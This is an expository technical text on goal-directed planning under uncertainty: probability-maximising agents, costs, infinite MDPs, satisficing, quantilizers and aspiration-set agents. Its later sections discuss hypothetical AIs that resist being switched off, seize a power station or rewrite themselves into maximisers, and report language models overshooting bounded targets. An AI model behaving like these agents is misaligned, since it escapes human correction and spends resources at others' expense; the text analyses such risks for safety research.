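A Bayesian planner averages over plausible models instead of assuming the worst one. It starts with a prior distribution over the transition probabilities and updates it after each observation. With a uniform prior, 20 successes in 20 tries give an expected success probability of 21/22 ≈ 0.95. With a prior equivalent to 90 successes in 100 earlier tries, the same data give 110/120 ≈ 0.92. If the prior is right, choosing the route with the highest expected success probability causes no bias, because that expectation already accounts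 for the possibility that the observed successes were partly luck. If the prior is too optimistic, the computed probability may still be too high.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP includes the current belief about the model in the state, so the planner can take into account what it will learn from an action. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) combines this with an automaton for an LTL formula. Before each action, the planner runs many simulations. Each simulation draws a model from the belief and uses it to move through a search tree whose states record the location, the belief and the automaton state. A simulation ends with value 0 if the automaton can no longer accept.

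On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to visit two goals in order and avoid an unsafe area. It succeeded in 99.41% of test runs after 75 training episodes, compared with 96.78% after 125 episodes for logically constrained reinforcement learning, which does not learn a model. On a task with three goals in order, leaving the automaton state out of the search tree reduced the success rate from 99.81% to 7.84%.

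Hau and Abate also used the learned model to make training safer. If the agent's preferred action was too likely to lead directly to an unsafe state, the agent took its second choice. Over 40 episodes, the average number of violations fell by about 13%, from 21.5 to 18.7, though the spread between training runs was about as large as the difference. These are measured results, and the method doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the probability of success.

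### How many disturbances break a policy

Ranges and beliefs both require some idea of how likely each outcome is. Grover and colleagues instead rate a policy by the number of disturbances needed to push its success probability below the required level. They argue that adding random noise to the model can hide fragile decisions because the results are averaged, and that assuming a hostile environment can rule out efficient routes unnecessarily.

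The breaking point can refer to the average number of disturbances or to the maximum allowed on any run. In the paper's example with an average of 1.1, the maximum is 2, because an adversary limited to one disturbance per run cannot break the policy. Computing the average for a given policy takes polynomial time, but the paper's algorithm for the maximum may take much longer.

Some policies still reach the goal after any finite number of disturbances. Suppose a robot starts three steps from its dock, and each push sends it back to the start. It will eventually arrive unless the pushes continue forever, so the relevant measure is how often they must occur to stop it. Here, one push every three steps is enough. A designer can use these measures to choose between policies with the same computed success probability and to find the states where a single disturbance does the most damage.

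### Testing the promise on fresh data

All these methods rely on assumptions about the data or the model, so the designer should also test the finished policy:

1. Before planning, set aside data or simulated environments for the final test. Use the rest to build the model, choose the policy and compute the promise.
2. Freeze the policy, including how it breaks ties. Write down the promised probability, the time limit and what counts as a failure.
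3. Fix the number of runs in advance, or use a confidence sequence. To support 0.999 with 95% confidence, plan for 2,995 runs without a failure or about 4,740 with at most one. A policy that is only slightly better than required will usually fail such a test. With a true success probability of 0.9995, it gets through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time.
4. If the agent will work in many environments, draw a new one for each run. Thousands of runs in one building say little about the next.
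5. Count every run, and treat timeouts as failures if the task has a deadline. Report the lower confidence bound next to the promise.
6. In separate runs, override the agent's actions in the states where the resilience analysis found it most fragile.
7. If the policy fails and the designer revises it, test the new version on new data. Even then, if ten inadequate policies each have a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 40%. A designer who expects to test several versions should divide the 5% among them in advance.

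## What the agent does when success is almost certain

Suppose a plan costs 10 and fails with probability 0.01. Before carrying it out, the agent can run up to ten checks. Each check costs 1 and halves the probability of failure. After n checks, the plan fails with probability 0.01/2ⁿ and the total cost is 10 + n, whether or not the plan works. The number of checks the agent runs depends on its objective.

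| Checks | Success probability | Expected cost with a penalty of 1,000 | Expected GUBS utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 20 | 9.8058 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 16 | 9.8464 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 14.5 | 9.8622 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 14.25 | 9.8657 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 14.625 | 9.8632 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 20.01 | 9.8186 |

The success probability rises with every check, so a MAXPROB agent makes all ten. A lexicographic agent does the same, because it considers cost only when success probabilities are tied, and here none are. The tenth check adds 1 to the cost of each mission and prevents about one failure per 102,400 missions.

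If failure carries a penalty D, an agent that makes n checks has an expected cost of 10 + n + 0.01D/2ⁿ. The k-th check lowers the failure probability by 0.01/2ᵏ, so it is worth making only if D exceeds 100 × 2ᵏ. This threshold is 800 for the third check and 1,600 for the fourth, so an agent with a penalty of 1,000 stops after three. Each doubling of the penalty adds only one check. With a penalty of a million and without the limit of ten checks, the agent would make 13.

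The GUBS column uses u(C) = exp(−0.01C), a bonus $K_g$ of 9 for reaching the goal, and a cost utility of 0 for failed runs. The expected utility is then

$$\Big(1-\frac{0.01}{2^n}\Big)\Big(e^{-0.01(10+n)}+9\Big).$$

The third check adds about 0.012 to utility by raising the success probability and subtracts about 0.009 by raising the cost. The fourth adds only 0.006 and subtracts about 0.009 again, so this agent also stops after three. The general bound guarantees only 90% of the best success probability here, but the agent achieves 99.9% of it. An agent that had already spent 500 on earlier work would make ten checks, because further costs would barely lower its utility. It would stop at ten even if more were available.

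If the designer requires a success probability of 0.995 at the lowest cost, the agent stops after one check. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) proposes this kind of requirement, in which the user supplies ε and the planner looks for a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The threshold also lets the planner ignore unlikely branches of the search. A plan with ten checks would meet the threshold too, so the agent stops after one only because it also minimizes cost.

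### Paying any price for any gain

Freire and Delgado prove that for any cost L, however large, and any gain δ > 0, however small, there is an MDP in which a lexicographic rule selects a policy that costs over L more than another policy but raises the success probability by less than δ.

The proof uses a single decision between two actions. The first always reaches the goal and costs more than L + 1. The second costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability between 1 − δ and 1. Under the lexicographic rule, the agent chooses the first action because its success probability is higher. If L is a million and δ is one in a billion, the agent incurs more than a million in extra cost on every run to prevent, on average, less than one failure per billion runs.

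Freire and Delgado motivate the theorem with a larger version of their river problem, in which the bridge is 10,000 meters away. Each stroke takes a swimmer one position across with probability 0.8 and one position downstream otherwise. If three successful strokes are enough to cross, a swimmer who starts 20 positions above the waterfall has about a one in 630 billion chance of going over it, but the lexicographic rule still selects the bridge.

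A penalty above 102,400 would also make the agent run all ten checks, but no fixed penalty matches the lexicographic rule in every problem.

### When success is certain

Suppose the agent can also hire either of two experts who are certain to succeed, one for 30 and the other for 3,000. Under MAXPROB, the agent can no longer choose to carry out the plan itself, even after ten checks, but the two experts rank equally. Its choice between them may depend on the order in which the program lists the actions.

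A lexicographic agent hires the cheaper expert. If that expert blocks a corridor for a day and the cost function does not include this, the agent ignores the blockage and would still choose that expert over a third who charged 31 and left the corridor free. A designer who cares about side effects therefore has to include them in the cost or make avoiding them another priority.

Once the probability of reaching the goal is 1, a MAXPROB agent is indifferent to further checks. A lexicographic agent avoids them because they use resources and can't raise the probability.

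Such ties occur throughout any finite MDP without dead ends, as Kolobov and colleagues found when they tested FRET. In an infinite MDP, success may be uncertain even without dead ends. Suppose an agent has no choices and moves one step away from its goal with probability 0.6 and one step closer with probability 0.4. The agent can still reach the goal from every state, but from ten steps away it has only about a 1.7% chance of doing so.

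Speed can serve as a tie-breaker even without a cost function. *Reachability and Safety Objectives in Markov Decision Processes on Long but Finite Horizons* (2019) uses a criterion called overtaking. One policy overtakes another if, from some time on, it always has the higher probability of having already reached the goal. The criterion does not rank every pair of policies. For example, suppose one policy succeeds with probability 1/2 at every step, while another repeats a cycle of three steps with success probabilities 0, 7/8 and 0. They are tied at the end of each cycle, with failure probability 1/8 after three steps, 1/64 after six and so on. Within each cycle, the first policy is ahead after one step and the second is ahead after two, so neither overtakes the other. A policy that succeeds with probability 7/8 at every step overtakes both.

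### Just below certainty

Without the experts, no number of checks makes success certain, and a MAXPROB agent always prefers a higher probability of success, however small the gain. In practice, the solver may not be precise enough to distinguish small gains. Suppose 20 checks are available and a lexicographic solver treats success probabilities within one in a million of the best as tied. It selects 14 checks, because the remaining six would add less than one in a million. The tolerance works like a small ε that nobody chose deliberately, and a more precise solver would make the agent check more.

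Rounding can also hide small gains in the probability of success. In double precision, the computed probability becomes exactly 1 after 48 checks, so the agent is indifferent to further checks.

The gains from further checks also depend on how accurate the model is. Suppose the plan has a flaw that the model omits, that no check can detect, and that makes the plan fail with probability 0.0001. The true success probability levels off just below 0.9999, but the computed probability keeps rising, so a MAXPROB agent continues to spend resources on checks that achieve almost nothing.

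### When the agent can always check once more

Without a limit on the number of checks, the agent can bring its success probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the optimal value is 1, but no policy attains it. An agent that acts after n checks still fails with probability 0.01/2ⁿ, and one that never acts never succeeds. Choosing the number of checks at random doesn't help, because the success probability is then an average of numbers below 1.

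*How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a ladder. At every rung, the agent can climb higher or turn off toward the goal. Turning off at a higher rung is more likely to succeed but never certain to, so no policy is optimal. Brázdil and colleagues note that a finite MDP always has an optimal policy. The checking problem has infinitely many states because the state has to record how many checks the agent has made.

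Having infinitely many actions to choose from can have the same effect, even in a model with only two locations. In an example from *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games* (2010), the agent must reach the goal before a deadline and can choose any action i = 1, 2, 3, …. Action i leads to the goal at rate 2 − 1/i, so each action is better than the one before it and none is optimal.

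Taking the highest-valued action at each step is the usual way to get a policy from the optimal values, but it fails here. After n checks, acting has a value of 1 − 0.01/2ⁿ. Checking again has a value of 1, because the agent could still get arbitrarily close to certainty before acting. Checking therefore always has the higher value, so the agent checks forever and its success probability is 0.

A robot that walks between the two rooms forever makes a similar mistake, but a solver can repair its policy by requiring progress, because taking the hatch is tied for best. That repair fails in the checking problem, where acting is never tied for best. Adding memory or randomness to the policy would not help either. According to *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024), if an MDP with countably many states has an optimal policy for reaching a goal, it has one that uses neither.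 In the checking problem, such a policy either acts after some fixed number of checks or never acts.

With a limit of a million checks, a MAXPROB agent makes all million and then acts. As the limit increases, its success probability approaches 1, but it acts later and later. A lexicographic agent compares costs only among policies with the highest success probability, and without a limit there are none, so considering cost doesn't help. Adding an expert who is certain to succeed at a cost of 30 would solve the problem, because the agent could then attain probability 1 and would hire the expert.

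The designer can also settle for a success probability within ε of the best. With ε equal to one in a million, it is enough to act after 14 checks. Kiefer and colleagues prove that such a policy exists for every reachability problem with countably many states. Their argument for a single start state, when each state has finitely many possible next states, goes as follows:

1. Take any policy whose success probability is within ε/2 of the best.
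2. Choose a number of steps n so large that successes after step n contribute at most ε/2.
3. Keep only the states that the agent can reach within n steps, and count leaving them as failure. There are finitely many, so this smaller problem has an optimal policy.

The optimal policy of the smaller problem is within ε of the best in the original. Ornstein proved a stronger theorem in 1969, showing that a single policy without memory or randomness can be within ε of the best from every start state at once.

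A finite penalty also makes the agent stop checking. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected cost eventually rises by almost 1 with each check, so three checks are still optimal. GUBS does not guarantee that the agent stops when checks are unlimited, because its utility of cost is bounded. Suppose the plan fails with probability 0.2 and each check removes only 0.5% of the remaining failure probability. With the same u and $K_g$ as before, the expected utility stays below 9 but approaches it as the number of checks grows. For any number of checks, some larger number is better, so this problem has no optimal policy either.

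### When the agent cannot see whether it has succeeded

Suppose now that the agent makes no checks before acting but can repeat the plan after a failure, and that repeating it after a success does no harm. Each attempt costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.99. An agent that can see the result stops after its first success, so it needs 1.01 attempts on average, at a cost of about 10.1.

If the agent cannot see the result, every further attempt still raises the probability that at least one has worked. After m attempts, the probability that all have failed is 0.01ᵐ, which is never 0. Repeating the plan forever is the only policy with success probability 1, so the maximum is attainable here, unlike in the checking problem. With a penalty of 1,000 for failure, the agent stops after one attempt, because a second would cost 10 and reduce the expected penalty by only 9.9.

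A noisy sensor reduces the doubt without removing it. If the sensor reports success or failure correctly 90% of the time, a positive report after one attempt raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.9989, and a negative one lowers it to 0.917. With a penalty of 1,000, a second attempt is worthwhile after a negative report but not after a positive one. Under MAXPROB, another attempt is always better, because no number of positive reports makes the probability exactly 1.

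*Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues, 2018) studies robots that don't know where their goal is. A rescue robot, for example, may know only which rooms could contain a victim. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible set of goal locations, and updates it as it searches. In the paper's model, the robot always recognizes a goal when it reaches one. If every observation either settles whether a location is a goal or gives no information, the robot can have only finitely many beliefs. Its problem then reduces to an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, with the belief as part of the state.

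When observations are noisy everywhere, the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps and has no upper limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that finding an optimal policy is computationally intractable in this case. Their robot stops only when it is certain that it is at a goal, and with a noisy sensor it may never be certain. The designer can instead let the agent stop at a chosen level of confidence. With the 90% sensor, three independent positive reports after the first attempt are enough for a confidence of 0.9999.

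### Reaching a goal and avoiding a danger forever

A "reach" objective ends when the agent reaches the goal. If the agent can see that it has arrived, nothing it does afterward can affect its success. Under an "always avoid" objective, a violation remains possible after any number of safe steps.

The agent that checks forever has probability 0 of carrying out the plan successfully, but endless checking is optimal for "always avoid" because the agent's probability of never suffering a failed plan is 1. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) recalls a general result behind this example. If each state has only finitely many possible next states, an "always avoid" objective has an optimal policy even when there are infinitely many states. The agent always moves to the state with the highest probability of staying safe. Following the same rule for "reach" can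 postpone success forever.

Avoidance becomes harder if the agent also has to act. Suppose it must carry out the plan every day, and a single failure counts as a violation. With three checks a day, the probability of failure is 0.00125 each day. The agent then has about a 63% chance of getting through a year without a failure, and its first failure comes after 800 days on average. Making ten checks a day only delays the first failure, because the probability of never failing is still 0 if the risk keeps recurring.

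The agent can do better by becoming more careful over time. If it makes i checks on day i, the total failure probability over all days is at most 0.01 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.01, so it avoids failure forever with probability at least 0.99. The number of checks can also grow much more slowly. With about 2 log₂ i checks on day i (about 20 on day 1,000 and 40 on day 1,000,000), the failure probability that day is about 0.01/i², and the total is still below 0.017.

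The 2017 paper gives a similarly structured example, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among infinitely many options with smaller and smaller risks. Every policy with finite memory, even a randomized one, has probability 0 of staying safe. A policy that counts its visits and chooses a safer option each time can stay safe with probability as close to 1 as the designer wants.

Lévy's zero-one law, which Kiefer and colleagues explain in a 2020 paper, shows why a fixed level of care is not enough. Under this law, along almost every run that stays safe forever, the probability of staying safe from the current day on approaches 1. For an agent that makes the same number of checks every day, this probability is the same each morning. It is below 1 because each day carries some risk, so it can't approach 1, and almost no run stays safe forever.

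### What a trained agent learns near certainty

The results so far describe optimal policies. A trained agent may behave differently because it has to learn from a limited number of runs. If it gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is

$$p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variance of the reward is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and about 0.00125 after three checks. With three checks, there is about an 88% chance that 100 training runs all succeed. If they do, all rewards are equal, and a learning rule that compares each reward with the batch average does not change the policy.

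The benefit of one more check shrinks as well. Going from three checks to four raises the success probability by 0.000625, and it takes about 19,000 runs of each policy for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Every further check doubles that number, so comparing nine checks with ten takes about 1.2 million runs of each. A learner may therefore stop adding checks long before a MAXPROB agent would. With a pure success reward, it also has almost no incentive to drop checks it makes out of habit. For example, an agent trained mostly on unreliable plans could learn to check everything many times and keep doing so when the plans are reliable.

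Deducting reward for each check can make the agent check too little. With a penalty of 1,000 for failure, three checks are better than two by 0.25 on average. But the third check lowers the reward by 1 on every run and only rarely prevents a failure. If each policy is run 100 times, there is about a 69% chance that no run fails, in which case two checks look better by 1. Reliably detecting the true difference takes about 240,000 runs of each policy.

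Discounting changes which policy is optimal. If each check takes one step and the reward for success is 1, an optimal agent with γ = 0.99 makes no checks, and one with γ = 0.999 makes three. Polar, Delgado and Freire, in *Reinforcement Learning with Utility-Based Semantic for Goals*, train agents with GUBS to avoid this problem, but failures are rare, so the agent still has little evidence from which to learn the intended trade-off.

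A designer should therefore measure how much a trained agent checks as well as how often it succeeds. The designer could vary the plan's initial failure probability and the penalty for each check to see whether the agent adjusts its checking or has learned a fixed routine.

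## Why a yes-or-no goal does not by itself limit effort

A yes-or-no goal corresponds to a utility function that is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. A MAXPROB agent maximizes expected utility, which here equals the probability of success. If its goal is to fill one bucket, it gains nothing by filling a second, but it can often raise the probability of success slightly by doing more, so it may not stop after doing what is necessary.

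### What two values leave out

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, explain that maximizing the probability of reaching a goal is guaranteed to maximize expected utility only if all successful outcomes have the same utility and all failures share the same lower one. Suppose an early delivery is worth 10, a late one 8 and no delivery 0. A slow plan that is certain to deliver late has an expected utility of 8. A fast plan that delivers early with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails has an expected utility of 9, but a planner that maximizes the probability of delivery selects the slow plan.

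Many ordinary requests don't fit the two-valued model. Someone who asks for three library books usually still wants two of them if the third is checked out, and someone who sends a driver on errands may care how much fuel the trip uses. Yet Haddawy and Hanks found that 55 of 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s used the model.

Wellman and Doyle (1991) make a similar objection in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, using the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get them quickly or slowly, and may slip on a peel along the way. Some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without them, so a planner that considers only whether the monkey gets bananas can choose badly.

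Wellman and Doyle propose a weaker definition, under which having bananas is a goal if the monkey never prefers being without them when everything else is equal. By this definition, having bananas after an hour's climb is at least as good as having none after the same climb. The definition does not compare having bananas after an hour's climb with having none and not climbing, so it leaves open how much effort the bananas are worth. Under the two-valued utility, any amount of effort is worthwhile if it makes success even slightly more likely. Wellman and Doyle also reject as unrealistic the assumption that every outcome with the goal is better than every outcome without it. This assumption later became an axiom of GUBS, stated in terms of runs and their costs.

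### Paperclips and a cauldron

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a highly capable AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. John Danaher summarizes the argument in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The AI judges whether it has succeeded through perception, which can be mistaken, so a sensible Bayesian agent never assigns a probability of exactly 0 to having failed. It therefore keeps making paperclips in case some are missing, and might build a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it could have failed. Bostrom allows exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation system and for a goal that also penalizes strategies with excessively wide-ranging impacts, as quoted in the blog post *Superintelligence* (2020).

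A second example comes from talks by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water adds no utility. But if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability. It might keep adding water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off too early.

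Soares identifies two problems with the broom's program. It maximizes expected utility, and its utility function omits most of what Mickey cares about, such as a flooded workshop (−10) or a death (−1,000,000). Suppose one more pail raises the probability of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9995 but floods the workshop with probability 0.01. The broom's expected utility rises by 0.0005, while Mickey's falls by 0.01 × 10 − 0.0005 = 0.0995. For Mickey, the pail is worth adding only if the risk of a flood is below 1 in 20,000.

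### Testing the premises

Both examples depend on four premises:

1. The agent always chooses the action with the highest probability of success.
2. However well things seem to have gone, the agent still assigns some probability to failure.
3. Some further action would lower that probability.
4. Nothing in the agent's objective counts against that action.

If all four hold at every step, the agent never stops. Each of them can fail, however.

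An exact MAXPROB planner, by definition, maximizes the probability of reaching the goal. The broom in Soares's example only looks for an action with a relatively high score, because it may not have time to evaluate them all. It could miss some small improvements, but it would find more of them with more computing time. A trained agent might not maximize at all when success is already nearly certain, because its training runs then contain so few failures to learn from.

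In an ordinary MDP, the agent always knows its state, so the premise about doubt fails. A robot that has reached the dock is certain of success, so it is indifferent to further action. But that certainty comes from the model. If the designer models the dock sensor as perfect, the robot will be certain it has arrived even when the real sensor is wrong.

When doubt remains, checking alone does not make success more likely. Suppose the paperclip agent is 99.9% sure that it has made a million. A recount detects an existing shortage 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The agent's confidence rises to about 99.99% after a clean recount and drops to 0 if the recount finds a shortage, so on average it stays at 99.9%. The recount helps only because the agent can then make any missing paperclips, and doing so raises its probability of success to 99.99%.

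A deadline therefore matters, because if the goal is to have a million paperclips by midnight, a recount after midnight cannot affect whether the agent succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, likewise suggests that long-term investments in infrastructure are less valuable when time horizons are short and goals take few resources to fulfill. But a deadline does not limit what the agent does before midnight, and an agent that is unsure whether its clock is right may still see some point in continuing afterward.

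Further action can also add risk. In the checking example from the previous section, the plan fails with probability 0.01 and each check halves that probability. Suppose each check also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the plan permanently. A MAXPROB agent stops after six checks, with a success probability of about 0.9992, because a seventh would lower the original risk of failure by about 0.00008 but add a risk of ruin of about 0.0001.

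The result is different if later checks can repair the damage. Suppose each check fixes an existing flaw with probability 1/2 and introduces one into a flawless plan with probability 0.0001. The failure probability then falls toward a limit of about 0.0002 without ever reaching it, so another check always helps a little and the agent never has a reason to stop.

The paperclip agent faces a similar risk if it seizes a power station to run a bigger computer, because people might destroy the paperclips in response. If this is more likely than the mistakes the computer would correct, a MAXPROB agent leaves the power station alone, but it still uses any safer method of checking it can find. Risk may therefore rule out the most drastic actions without limiting the agent's total effort.

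The last premise, that nothing counts against further action, is true of MAXPROB by definition. If effort does have a price, the upper limit on utility becomes useful. Let p be the success probability if the agent stops now, and let c be the price of one unit of effort, measured in units of utility. Further effort can add at most 1 − p to the expected utility, so the agent will spend on average no more than

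$$\frac{1-p}{c}$$

further units of effort. With p = 0.999 and a price of 0.0001 per pail, the broom adds at most ten more pails on average. This is equivalent to a dead-end penalty of 10,000 if each pail costs 1. If the broom instead earned one point per pail, the same price would never stop it. The limit on utility therefore restrains the agent only in combination with a price. The price can be indirect, as when an agent with another task loses time for it by recounting paperclips.

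### Pricing effort or impact

The most direct way to limit effort is to include its downsides in the objective. Haddawy and Hanks do this by combining a utility function for each goal with one for the resources the agent uses. Bostrom's exception for goals that penalize wide-ranging impacts has the same purpose but covers more than resources.

It is difficult to decide what the penalty should cover. A broom penalized for each pail it carries may flood the workshop by diverting a river instead. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an optimizer often sets variables missing from its objective to extreme values. An agent might also avoid the penalty by building another machine to do the work, unless the penalty covers what that machine does.

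### Stopping at a sufficient probability

Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that decision-makers often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, which he called satisficing. For this to limit an agent's effort, the threshold for "good enough" has to apply to the probability of success, so that the agent may stop once it is, for example, 95% sure. A threshold on the outcome, such as "at least a million paperclips", does not limit effort, because an agent that maximizes its probability of meeting that threshold is a MAXPROB agent.

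Danaher reports Bostrom's objection that the agent might reach a 95% probability of achieving its goal in a way that people would not find natural. A threshold alone permits every plan that meets it, however extreme, so it limits effort only if the agent also minimizes cost.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, raises a different problem. A maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position. For a satisficer that can rewrite its own program, the easiest way to meet its threshold may therefore be to turn itself into a maximizer.

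A reader's comment on the post gives an example in which this is the only way. Sally is on a game show, and her threshold is an expected prize of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her threshold. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected prize to 9. Dividing these numbers by ten turns them into success probabilities, with a threshold of 0.9.

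Sally's problem arises because she applies the threshold to each decision separately. If she could commit to a complete strategy before the toss, she could plan to turn down the 9 without changing her program. A planner that computes a whole policy in advance can do the same. This solves the problem in the example, but becoming a maximizer would still meet the threshold. The designer would need a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, and that rule would have to account for what the new maximizer would do later.

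*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. Its method, SITAlign, optimizes one primary objective while requiring each of the other criteria to meet its own threshold. SITAlign runs while the model generates answers, so it requires no retraining. But because it still optimizes the primary objective, a threshold limits effort only if one of the other criteria measures effort. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization of rewards.

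### Choosing at random among good plans

A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected return and chooses at random from the top n%. The base distribution might describe what people usually do. For a yes-or-no goal, the expected return is the probability of success.

Suppose the base distribution consists of 100 equally likely plans written by people, and only one makes all ten checks. A MAXPROB agent always selects that plan. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% selects it one time in ten. Sampling from the top 10% makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If a harmful plan has a probability of one in a million in the base distribution, the quantilizer selects it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

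This protection depends on harmful plans being rare in the base distribution. It also weakens as the agent becomes more selective, because choosing only from the top 1% of plans can make a harmful plan 100 times as likely. Small risks add up when the agent makes many choices. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, add that describing a task with a single number is often too restrictive.

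### Aiming for a range

Dima and colleagues propose agents that aim for an aspiration set, a range of acceptable results. The designer chooses several quantities to track and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. In one of their examples, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The quantities can also be probabilities of events. For the cauldron, the designer could ask for a probability of at least 0.95 that it is full and at most 0.001 that the workshop floods.

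With a single quantity, the algorithm computes, for each action, the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still achieve afterward. The agent chooses one action freely and, if that action would take the expected total outside the target range, mixes it with another action to bring the expected total back into range. It then passes an updated target to the next state.

Suppose the target is a success probability of exactly 0.85. The agent can achieve any success probability between 0.9 and 1 if it checks its plan, and any between 0.6 and 0.8 if it does not. It can check with probability 0.5, aiming for 0.9 if it checks and 0.8 if it does not. Its overall success probability is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. A higher probability would miss the target, so the agent has no reason to keep checking.

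Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any achievable target in a finite MDP where it can never return to an earlier state. The icy ramp does not qualify, because a creeping robot can slide back to the top. It would qualify if the designer set a deadline and included the step count in the state. The computation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

Because many policies can meet the same target, the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. One criterion measures how unpredictable the agent could make its environment from a given state. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against optimizing these criteria fully, since that could bring back the problems of maximization. Their agent instead chooses actions at random, favoring those that score well.

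The guarantee covers only averages of the listed quantities. An agent can keep those averages within their limits and still exceed the limits on individual runs, and it may reach its target by harmful means that the designer did not list. An upper limit on success is also a poor choice when failure would be very harmful. For example, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system should not aim for a success probability of 0.85 when it could achieve 0.99.

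### Language models with bounded targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect bounded targets over long tasks. It ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in four simple text simulations. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps per simulation. At every step, the model received the current numbers, its separate rewards and the full history.

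In one simulation, each of two models had to keep a single level near a target. At each step, the model could raise the level by any whole number or leave it alone, and then the level changed randomly by between −5 and 3. The model earned 1 point per unit it added, but lost 10 points per unit of distance whenever the level was more than 10 away from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

With two independent levels, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes drove one level far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level, which ended 227 above its target. In another trial, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 in one step, and ended 10,978 above the target. The penalty by then was about 110,000 points per step, while adding 325 units earned only 325 points. To correct the error,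 the model only had to stop adding and wait, as it had done with a single level.

In a third simulation, the models could add up to ten units per step, split between two totals. Each additional unit was worth less as a total grew, so an even split was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave every unit to one total from step 11 onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Near the end, a unit added to the smaller total would have been worth about seven times as much as one added to the larger. GPT-4o mini made a similar mistake in one trial, even though its instructions included a hint to balance the totals.

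In a simulation of a renewable food supply, GPT-4o mini often harvested too little rather than too much. In one trial it repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and then 4 units while the supply stayed at its maximum of 20. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy patterns in their own earlier actions, which could explain both this cycle and some of the runaway increases. They also consider a learned tendency to maximize and difficulty keeping track of several objectives. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The paper describes selected failures and does not report how often each occurred in either model.

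These language models are not MAXPROB planners. A MAXPROB agent overdoes a task because more effort raises its probability of success, whereas the models lost points by overshooting. They also saw the exact levels, so doubt about success cannot explain the overshooting. The results show that these models could drift away from a bounded target they had been following, but they don't test the paperclip argument.

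A direct test would give an agent a task it can finish, a slightly unreliable report of success, and the option to check and repair its work. Experimenters could vary the reliability of the report and the penalty for each check. If the argument describes the agent correctly, the agent should keep checking when checks are useful and carry no penalty, stop when the penalty outweighs the benefit, and stop at the deadline if the task has one.
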